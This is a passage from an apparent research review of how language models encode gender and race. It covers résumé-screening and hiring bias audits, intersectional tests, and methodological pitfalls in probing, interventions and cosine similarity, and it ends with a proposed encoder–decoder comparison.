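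This comes closer to an interaction but does not establish one. If a model shifted all Black names one unit towards the male side, Black women would look less feminine than white women and Black men more masculine than white men, but the difference between women and men would be the same in both racial groups. Ruling this out would require the scores for all four groups.

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026), a newer encoder study, tested the predictions of a version of BERT for medical text. In otherwise identical sentences, the model gave "refused" a lower probability for white women than for white men. For "agitated", the probabilities shifted in opposite directions for subgroups within minority groups, a difference that averaging by race alone would have hidden. The result for "refused" has a p-value of 0.043, and an audit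 that checks many words will produce some p-values this low by chance.

### Résumé search with a decoder's hidden states

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) provides the clearest subgroup results for decoders. Wilson and Caliskan tested three search models, E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, all built on the decoder Mistral-7B. These models represent job descriptions and résumés as vectors taken from the last layer, then rank the résumés by the cosine similarity between the vectors. Any bias in these hidden states therefore affects the ranking directly, without the model generating any text.

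The team took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and put a name at the top of each résumé. They used 20 first names for each of four groups, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to it and tested whether one group appeared more often than the other. Nine occupations and three models gave 27 tests per comparison.

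| Groups compared | First group favoured, % of tests | Second group favoured, % | No significant difference, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men, white women | 18.5 | 25.9 | 55.6 |
| Black men, Black women | 14.8 | 66.7 | 18.5 |
| White women, Black women | 48.1 | 25.9 | 26 |
| White men, Black men | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Gender made little consistent difference among white names, but among Black names the models usually favoured women. The models favoured white men over Black men in every test. This pattern of bias is intersectional, although the percentages show only how often the tests found a significant difference, not how large each gap was.

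When Wilson and Caliskan pooled the names across race, men were favored in 51.9% of tests and women in 11.1%, even though women did at least as well as men within each race. Pooling changes which résumés make the top 10%, which may explain some of the mismatch. But anyone who saw only the pooled figures would conclude that these systems mainly disadvantage women, and would overlook the disadvantage to Black men.

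The race results depend heavily on the choice of names. To reflect the US population, the team chose white names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large text collection as the Black names. When the team used equally frequent names instead, Black names were favored in 51.9% of the tests and white names in 22.2%, which reverses the main finding on race.

This problem largely does not affect the comparisons between Black women and Black men or between white women and white men, because within each race the women's and men's names were about equally frequent from the start. The two gender gaps that make up the interaction are therefore more trustworthy than the race gaps.

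Names differ in how tokenizers split them as well as in frequency. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) counted how many names a tokenizer keeps whole. At least one of the tokenizers it examined kept 64.8% of names associated with white men whole, but only 12.1% of those associated with Black women. In every name-based test in this section, a difference between the hidden states of two names may therefore partly reflect how the tokenizer splits them.

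The three search models also differ in their biases. Only GritLM ever favoured women overall, and only E5-Mistral ever favoured Black names. All three started from the same decoder, so the later training must have changed the bias, just as differences in training led to different biases in BERT and RoBERTa.

### Hiring decisions by chat models

Chat models can also score candidates directly. Researchers usually audit these scores by putting a randomly chosen name on each résumé and asking the model for a score from 0 to 100, as *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) did with OpenAI's GPT. According to Kitahara and Yamaguchi, one such audit of more than 360,000 résumés found that leading models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave Black men lower scores and favoured Black women.

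That resembles the result for résumé search, but two groups are not enough to show an interaction between race and gender. For example, Black men might score two points below white men, and Black women one point above white men. If white women scored three points above white men, a bonus for all women and a penalty for all Black candidates would explain these scores. If white women scored the same as white men, the bonus would be specific to Black women.

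Newer models tend to favour women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often 13 models answered "yes" to male and female candidates who were otherwise identical. Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap. The others favoured women, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, at 5.80 points.

The race gaps and gender gaps were correlated across models. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model to favour white candidates, and the two models without a gender gap were among those that favoured Black candidates least. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests that the training that makes models safe and helpful causes both gaps. If the preferences for women and for Black candidates simply added up, models with this training would rank Black women first and white men last. The low scores for Black men in the larger audit do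 not fit that order, but the two studies tested different models, so their results may not conflict.

A gap between two groups also does not show whether a model penalises one or rewards the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore compared each named résumé with a copy that had no name. One Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate for a fraud-related job a lower score when the résumé had a name, whether male or female. A Claude model gave a well-qualified HR candidate a higher score with either a male or a female name, and a DeepSeek model did so only with female names. Having a name evidently affects the score in itself, which comparing women with men would not reveal.

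The wording of the job advertisement also affects candidates' scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six open decoders with 3 to 8 billion parameters and stated each candidate's gender or race explicitly. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" lowered women's scores, with an effect of 0.31 on a scale from 0 (the two sets of scores overlap completely) to 1 (they do not overlap). Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered non-white candidates' scores much more, with effects of 0.65 to 0.76. The four main experiments varied gender and race separately, so each figure measures bias related to gender alone or race alone.

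Checking a model's stories for gender bias alone can miss a larger disparity in ethnicity. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), chat models wrote stories about workers in 25 occupations. The disparity was about 2% for gender but above 10% both for ethnicity and for the two combined. The combined figure need not reflect an interaction between gender and ethnicity, because a model that rarely writes about an ethnic group will also rarely write about the women in that group.

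### Can one gender direction serve every group?

The studies of Llama and other decoders applied a single gender direction to everyone. May and colleagues note that the stereotype of the angry Black woman contradicts common associations with women in general, and they think this suggests that the supposedly neutral category "women" is implicitly white. A direction computed from the word "woman" might therefore describe white women better than Black women.

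Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, ran the closest thing to a direct test. They studied how hints about a user's identity change the films that five decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters recommend. A user might mention a Kwanzaa celebration, for example, without ever stating their race. For each conversation with hints there was a neutral one on the same topics, and the team subtracted the hidden states at the last token:

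ΔA = A(conversation with hints) − A(neutral conversation)

Other conversations combined two hints about race with two about gender. If the model represents the two attributes independently, the combined difference should be the sum of the separate ones:

ΔA(Black and female) = ΔA(Black) + ΔA(female)

This is another way of writing the test with d_Black and d_white. If the sum holds for every combination, the difference between female and male is the same whatever the user's race. Yan and colleagues could reliably reconstruct the combined differences from the separate ones, which supports using one gender direction for several groups, at least as an approximation. A good reconstruction can still miss a small interaction, because the two main parts account for most of the vector.

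The effects of race and gender on the recommendations were not always additive. In Llama-3-8B, hints that the user was Black instead of white raised the share of films stereotypically linked to race by 26 percentage points when other hints indicated a woman, but by only 10 when they indicated a man. Such interactions were rare, and only 12 across all models and pairs of attributes remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

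The overall change in the recommendations was also 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate changes. This may be because any change to a conversation can alter a list of films slightly, so adding the separate changes counts that effect twice. A list of five films also has limited room for both kinds of stereotype.

The team then removed the direction for one attribute while the model was generating its answer. This often suppressed that attribute's influence, and worked as well as or better than telling the model to ignore demographics. But whether the other attribute's influence stayed intact depended strongly on the model and the attribute. If gender and race were fully separate inside the models, removing one should never affect the other.

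These results concern a user's gender, which the model has to infer from hints, and they may not hold for a person described in a text, such as a nurse or a job candidate. An and colleagues have data that could extend the test. They sampled their 470 first names from several racial and ethnic groups but used one gender direction for all of them. If the names were matched for frequency and number of tokens, checking whether the resulting score predicts gender equally well for Black and white names would show how far that direction can be trusted.

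### Skin tone in vision-language models

Some questions in the activation-replacement study of vision-language models mentioned skin tone and hair. The study also estimated how much each attribute alone shifted the answers.

| Attribute | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | InstructBLIP-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.62 |
| Skin tone | +0.04 | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| Hair colour | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.38 |
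| Hair type | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.03 |

The effect of skin tone rose from 0.04 in LLaVA-1.5 to 0.26 in LLaVA-NeXT, which the team attributes to the newer model's stronger image encoder. The models differ in other ways too, so the encoder is only one possible explanation. The figures may also be imprecise, because the layer effects for these questions are all multiples of 1/190, which suggests that they come from far fewer than the stated 1,000 photographs. If so, the 0.04 could easily be due to chance, though the 0.26 probably is not.

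None of this tests for intersectional bias. The skin-tone figure is an average over women and men, as was the overall race gap in the hiring example. A model could be much more sensitive to skin tone in pictures of women than in pictures of men and still score 0.26. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* acknowledges that its analysis does not capture full intersectional bias.

A proper test would measure the gender effect separately for people with darker and lighter skin in the same occupations, then calculate the difference. Counterfactual images would suit this test because they show the same scene with a different person in it. The study mentions a collection of 171,000 such images by Howard and colleagues. For each skin tone, researchers could replace the activations from one picture with those from another that differs only in the person's gender, and see whether the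 same layers respond.

### Gender beyond two categories

Nearly all the methods described so far exclude non-binary people by design. A score along a gender direction cannot distinguish a text about a non-binary person from one that gives no gender or one that mentions a woman and a man equally often, because all three could score near zero. A probe with two classes has to assign a non-binary person to one of them.

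Some of the methods, such as minimum description length probing, would be easy to extend to more classes, but the data is lacking. The biographies in the encoder study have only two gender labels, and Guo and Caliskan note that the survey behind their stereotype words also treats gender as binary. They say their method could handle more categories but that no suitable data existed to test this.

Images raise a further problem because a photograph does not show how a person identifies. The gender labels in FACET, the main photo collection in the activation-replacement study, record annotators' impressions, which may be wrong for transgender and non-binary people. A model that agrees with the labels has only matched those impressions. The LALS score of Marin-Llobet and colleagues needs no such labels, but its scale runs only from female to male, so a model that represented a worker as non-binary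 would still score somewhere between the two.

*Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025) tested model outputs with HONEST, which counts how often a model completes a sentence about a person with a hurtful word. The table gives the percentages of hurtful completions for US English. Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder, and the others are decoders.

| Model | Female terms | Male terms | Non-binary terms |
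|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.0 | 23.0 | 26.6 |
| BLOOM-7B | 26.0 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Flan-T5-base | 6.2 | 5.6 | 6.8 |

All four models produced hurtful completions most often for non-binary terms, and the same was true in British English. In German, however, BLOOM's rate was lowest for non-binary terms, at 0.8% compared with 1.3% for female and 2.1% for male terms. The gaps between genders are small compared with the differences between models. Words for non-binary people may also appear unusually often in texts about discrimination, which would make hurtful completions more likely.

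Hurtful language is also a different problem from misgendering, which is referring to someone with the wrong pronoun or gendered word. The Ettin experiment counted how often models chose "they", but only for people whose gender was unknown. A model that often chose "they" in that experiment could still write "she" about someone who uses "they" or a newer pronoun such as "xe" (a neopronoun).

To test for misgendering, a researcher could state the pronoun first, as in "Sam uses the pronoun xe. Sam said that", and compare the probabilities of "xe", "they", "she" and "he" as the next word. If the tokenizer splits "xe" into pieces, the researcher has to multiply the pieces' probabilities. Replacing "Sam" with "Emily" or "James" would show whether the gender a name suggests overrides the stated pronoun. Swapping the hidden states at the name between those versions, layer by layer, would then show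 where in the model this happens.

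## Why results from different architectures are hard to compare

A probe can score higher on Llama than on BERT even if Llama does not encode more gender information. The two models' hidden states differ in length and in how their values are distributed, and both differences can change the score.

### Longer hidden states let a probe memorise more

BERT-base represents each token with 768 numbers, and a decoder with 7 or 8 billion parameters typically uses 4,096. A linear probe for two classes learns one weight per number plus a constant, so it has 769 adjustable values for BERT and 4,097 for the decoder. Such a probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, if there are no more texts than adjustable values. With 3,000 training biographies, a probe on the decoder could therefore fit every label without detecting gender, while a probe on BERT generally could not.

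Testing on new texts catches this kind of memorisation only if nothing the probe memorised turns up again in the test data. Words and names often do. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and remembering its label. They then calculated

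selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

On ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned the random labels with 71.2% accuracy. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. Part-of-speech accuracy alone would make the two probes look equally informative.

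The same could happen between architectures. Suppose a probe predicts whether a job title is stereotypically female or male, with these invented results:

| Model | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 768 numbers per token | 84% | 58% | 26 |
| Decoder, 4,096 numbers per token | 90% | 79% | 11 |

The decoder's probe scored six points higher, which suggests stronger gender associations. But the probe was also much better at learning arbitrary labels, so it could easily have gained those six points by memorising job titles.

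Selectivity can also change which layer looks most important. Probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% to 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 to 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which raises the probe's accuracy without revealing anything about grammar.

A control task would also help with the sign-off names in Llama-3.2-3B. Assigning each of the 20 names a random label and retraining the probe would show how much of its original accuracy came from recognising individual names.

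Control tasks are harder to design for whole texts, as Belinkov points out. Every biography is different, so a probe trained on shuffled gender labels can memorise nothing that helps with the test texts, and its accuracy will be close to chance whatever its size. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% on a two-class task. A control can measure memorisation only if each random label is assigned to something that recurs across texts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigned one random label to each position in a model's reasoning. For biographies, a researcher could assign one to each first name.

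Even then, selectivity does not make two architectures comparable. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that hidden states contain the identity of the word they represent, which is all the control task requires. A high control score may therefore come from the model and not the probe. The invented decoder could score 79% on random labels because it preserves job titles better than the encoder does.

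The encoder study used a different baseline, an untrained copy of each network, whose vectors are as long as the trained model's. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a linear probe on an untrained network got 96.3% of the parts of speech right, almost as many as on ELMo's second layer. Comparing each model with its own untrained copy removes much of the effect of vector length. But the baseline has to come from the same position in the text. Near the start of a biography, an untrained encoder's vectors can already contain traces of a later "she", which is impossible in a decoder.

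The encoder study used minimum description length probing, which also penalises memorisation. Voita and Titov found that this method does not need the tuning that ordinary probes require. But vector length can still affect how quickly the probe learns from the first small blocks of labels.

### A model may not use what a probe finds

Even a fair probe would not show whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this in BERT-base by removing grammatical information from its final hidden states. They trained a linear probe, erased the directions it relied on, trained another, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common class. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

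| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction, before → after | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% → 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 93.5% | 94.0% → 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Where phrases start | 85.1% | 94.0% → 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find the starts of phrases fairly well, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. BERT could see the word it had to predict in this test, which explains the high scores. When the word was masked, removing the information lowered the score by about one percentage point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The same could be true of gender, so the high compression in BERT's last layer does not show that BERT uses gender there.

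Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found a flaw in the removal method. To erase detailed parts of speech, the method had removed hundreds of directions from vectors of only 768 numbers. In the repeat, removing equally many random directions did even more damage, so the drop could not be attributed to the missing grammar. A gentler method, which uses class averages to remove one direction per class, lowered word prediction from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing random directions left it at 93.9%. BERT seems to use parts of speech, and the gentler method gives much better evidence of this.

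Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data to retest phrase boundaries. But removing too much should only make a model worse, so the flaw cannot easily explain why BERT did not get worse.

Removing directions also affects large and small models differently. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 36 directions to erase information about where phrases start, a property with two classes, like gender in most of these studies. That is 4.7% of the dimensions in BERT-base but only 0.9% in a decoder with 4,096. A larger drop in BERT's performance could therefore reflect greater general damage, so each model needs its own control in which random directions are removed.

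Erasing one direction causes less damage but may miss other copies of the information. *Refit the Probe* makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". If the output does not change after the erasure, researchers should train a new probe on the altered states to check whether the information is gone.

Information in a decoder's hidden states can also have little visible effect on its writing. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, had Gemma-3-4B write 270 research article introductions in the role of a British or Chinese academic. A probe on the hidden states of the generated words identified the nationality with 96.8% accuracy at layer 18, but the full texts showed no significant differences between nationalities. The prompt stated the nationality, so the probe may have detected only information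 carried over from the prompt. With 270 texts, the comparison could also have missed small differences in style.

### Interventions can create unnatural hidden states

Changing a hidden state tests more directly whether the model uses the information in it, but the changed state may be one that the model would never produce on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example. Suppose a model's hidden states have two numbers and always lie within a circle of radius 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. Replacing the second number in (1, 0) with the second number in (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Vig and colleagues used the same kind of replacement on neurons in GPT-2, although not every replacement takes a state outside its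 natural range.

Grant and colleagues also examined three common intervention methods in real networks, including one that adds the average difference between two groups. All three produced states that differed measurably from natural ones. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the unnatural state activates normally inactive parts of the network, because the model may then give the expected answer through computations it never uses in normal operation.

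The experiment that added a female direction to the image tokens of faceless workers carries this risk, because the altered tokens may have been further in that direction than tokens from real pictures of women. Comparing the two sets of tokens would test this.

*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* reports a cosine similarity of at least 0.9984 as evidence that its blended activations stayed within the natural range. However, activations can differ greatly even when their cosine similarity is high.

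### A few large numbers can dominate cosine similarity

Take two hidden states with three numbers each:

u = (100, 2, −1) and v = (100, −2, 1)

cos(u, v) = (10,000 − 4 − 1) / (10,000 + 4 + 1) ≈ 0.999

The two vectors are almost identical by cosine similarity. Without the first number, their similarity is −1, so they point in exactly opposite directions. If the model represented gender in the last two numbers, the cosine similarity of the full vectors would barely reflect this difference.

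Real models have such dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, calculated how much each dimension i contributes to the cosine similarity of two tokens:

contribution of dimension i = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They averaged this over 500,000 random token pairs. They also removed the largest contributors and measured how much of the original variation in similarity the remaining dimensions could explain.

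| Model and layer | Average similarity of random tokens | Share from the top dimension | Variation explained without the top dimension | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa-base, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |

A similarity of 0.7 between "nurse" and "she" would be well above average in this layer of BERT but well below average in GPT-2. The dimensions that dominate the similarity scores also have much less effect on the models' predictions than on the scores, although this mismatch is smaller in BERT's final layer.

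The attention pattern alone can shift the scale of cosine similarities. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) enabled attention in both directions in a Llama model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the similarities rose at every layer.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 models and found that cosine similarity works poorly when much of the variation lies in a few directions. Model size does not seem to cause the problem. Two search models from the résumé study are both built on Mistral-7B, but E5-Mistral has the problem and SFR-Embedding-Mistral does not. This matters when researchers use cosine similarity to infer what a model associates with women or men. It does not undermine the résumé results, because those systems rank candidates by cosine similarity, so any distortion affects real candidates.

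Many larger decoders have even more extreme values, known as massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual definition, a value above 100 that is also at least 1,000 times the median. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in only two dimensions of Llama-2-7B, at the first word and at punctuation such as a full stop. The comparison of gender and occupation words in Llama 2 may have avoided them, because it didn't measure the first word or punctuation and the values shrink in the final layers, but an average over all tokens would include them.

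These values can also distort interventions. When Owen and colleagues set them to zero in Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 5.1 to almost 9,000, but setting them to their average left it unchanged. The model evidently depends on the large values, but they contain little or no information about the particular text. Suppose a gender direction has a weight of 0.05 in a dimension where the activation is 1,000. That dimension alone adds 50 to the component that an erasure would remove, and that 50 may have nothing to do with gender.

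Bouchouchi and colleagues erased a gender direction at every token in Llama-3.1-8B, including the first, so massive activations could have affected their result. The risk varies between models. In Gemma-2-9B, setting massive activations to zero raised perplexity only from 6.4 to 7.1. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in one version of OLMo 2.

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations to a single input dimension of one feed-forward network. The position of this dimension is fixed within a model, so researchers can identify the affected tokens in advance.

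Standardising the hidden states, by subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation, corrects much of the distortion. In the three-number example, the first number becomes zero and the opposition between the two vectors becomes visible. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardised similarities agreed better with people's judgements of how similar words are. Parupudi got better results on the affected models by comparing the rank order of the numbers in each vector.

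### The strongest models are closed to outside researchers

Probes and interventions require access to a model's hidden states, but the companies behind the strongest commercial models generally let outsiders see only the output. Weller and colleagues also note that many details of the best language models are now unpublished. Outside researchers can test how these models write stories or score job candidates, but they can't determine which layers represent gender.

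Most of the hidden-state studies described here used open models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Some models had 13 or 14 billion, and the largest, in the study of step-by-step reasoning, had 32 billion. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* notes that its findings are untested in models with 34 or 70 billion. Only the developer of a closed model, or someone the developer gives access to it, could measure gender layer by layer in that model.

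### A matched comparison

In 2021, Belinkov wrote that researchers should ideally compare different architectures trained on the same data, but that such experiments were lacking. The Ettin pairs now make this comparison possible. The encoder and decoder in each pair have hidden states of the same length, from 256 numbers in the smallest pair to 1,792 in the largest, so identical probes fit both. Weller and colleagues also released more than 200 intermediate versions, which researchers could use to see when during training a gender pattern appears.

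The experiment could go as follows:

1. Take the biographies from the encoder study in two versions, the original and one without names and gender words. Give each model the biography twice, followed by "This person said that", and add a mask at the end for the encoders.
2. Read the hidden states at the job title in the second copy, as an average over that copy, and at the point where the model predicts the next word. That point is the mask in an encoder and "that" in a decoder.
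3. Standardise the hidden states and calculate compression for every layer with the same linear probe. Do the same for an untrained copy of each model, and use random labels for first names as a control task on the original biographies.
4. Swap the gender component of a hidden state with the one from the same biography with its gender words reversed. Measure the change in the probability of "she" relative to "he", and repeat the swap with a random direction.

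Step 4 uses a component from a real text, which keeps the change along that direction realistic, though the combined state could still be unusual. Each model predicts a single pronoun at the end of the text, so the same scoring rule would apply to both architectures. This avoids the mismatch between masks and whole sentences in the original Ettin test.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that gender compression in encoders falls through most of the network and peaks in the last layer. The matched experiment could support or contradict the transfer of this pattern to decoders:

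| Result on the original biographies | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Both architectures show the fall and the final peak at all three reading positions | The pattern transfers to decoders |
| Encoders show it, but decoders peak earlier and then decline | The pattern does not transfer |
| Both show it only where the model predicts the pronoun | The next word matters more than the architecture |
| Neither shows it | The pattern may be specific to BERT and similar older encoders |

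The biographies without gender words would show whether the pattern also holds for gender associations or only for stated gender. The swaps would show whether the layers with the highest compression are the ones that influence the pronoun. A swap in the last layer at the prediction point would probably change the pronoun in any model, so swaps in earlier layers would be more informative.

Each size has only one trained model of each kind, but comparing six pairs provides some protection against chance results. If architecture made no difference, all six pairs would differ in the same direction only about once in 32 experiments.

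### Would small models be informative about large ones?

The strongest objection to this experiment is that its largest models have only 1 billion parameters and no chat training. Even within the Ettin suite, the pronoun preferences of the four smaller pairs did not carry over to the two larger ones. Chat training could also change the layer pattern, and massive activations may cause problems in large decoders that do not occur in small ones.

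However, the encoder finding comes from small models. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, so the Ettin pairs with 68 million and 150 million are close to the right size for testing whether that finding depends on architecture.

To extend the Ettin result, researchers could run the same tests on the base and chat versions of open decoders with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. These decoders have no matching encoders, but the tests would show whether a decoder's layer pattern changes with size or chat training. If the pattern stayed the same, the small pairs would be a reasonable guide to larger models. If it changed with size, the Ettin result would apply only to small models. There is some reason to expect that chat training would not overturn the pattern, because Qwen2-VL's was broadly similar before and after instruction tuning.
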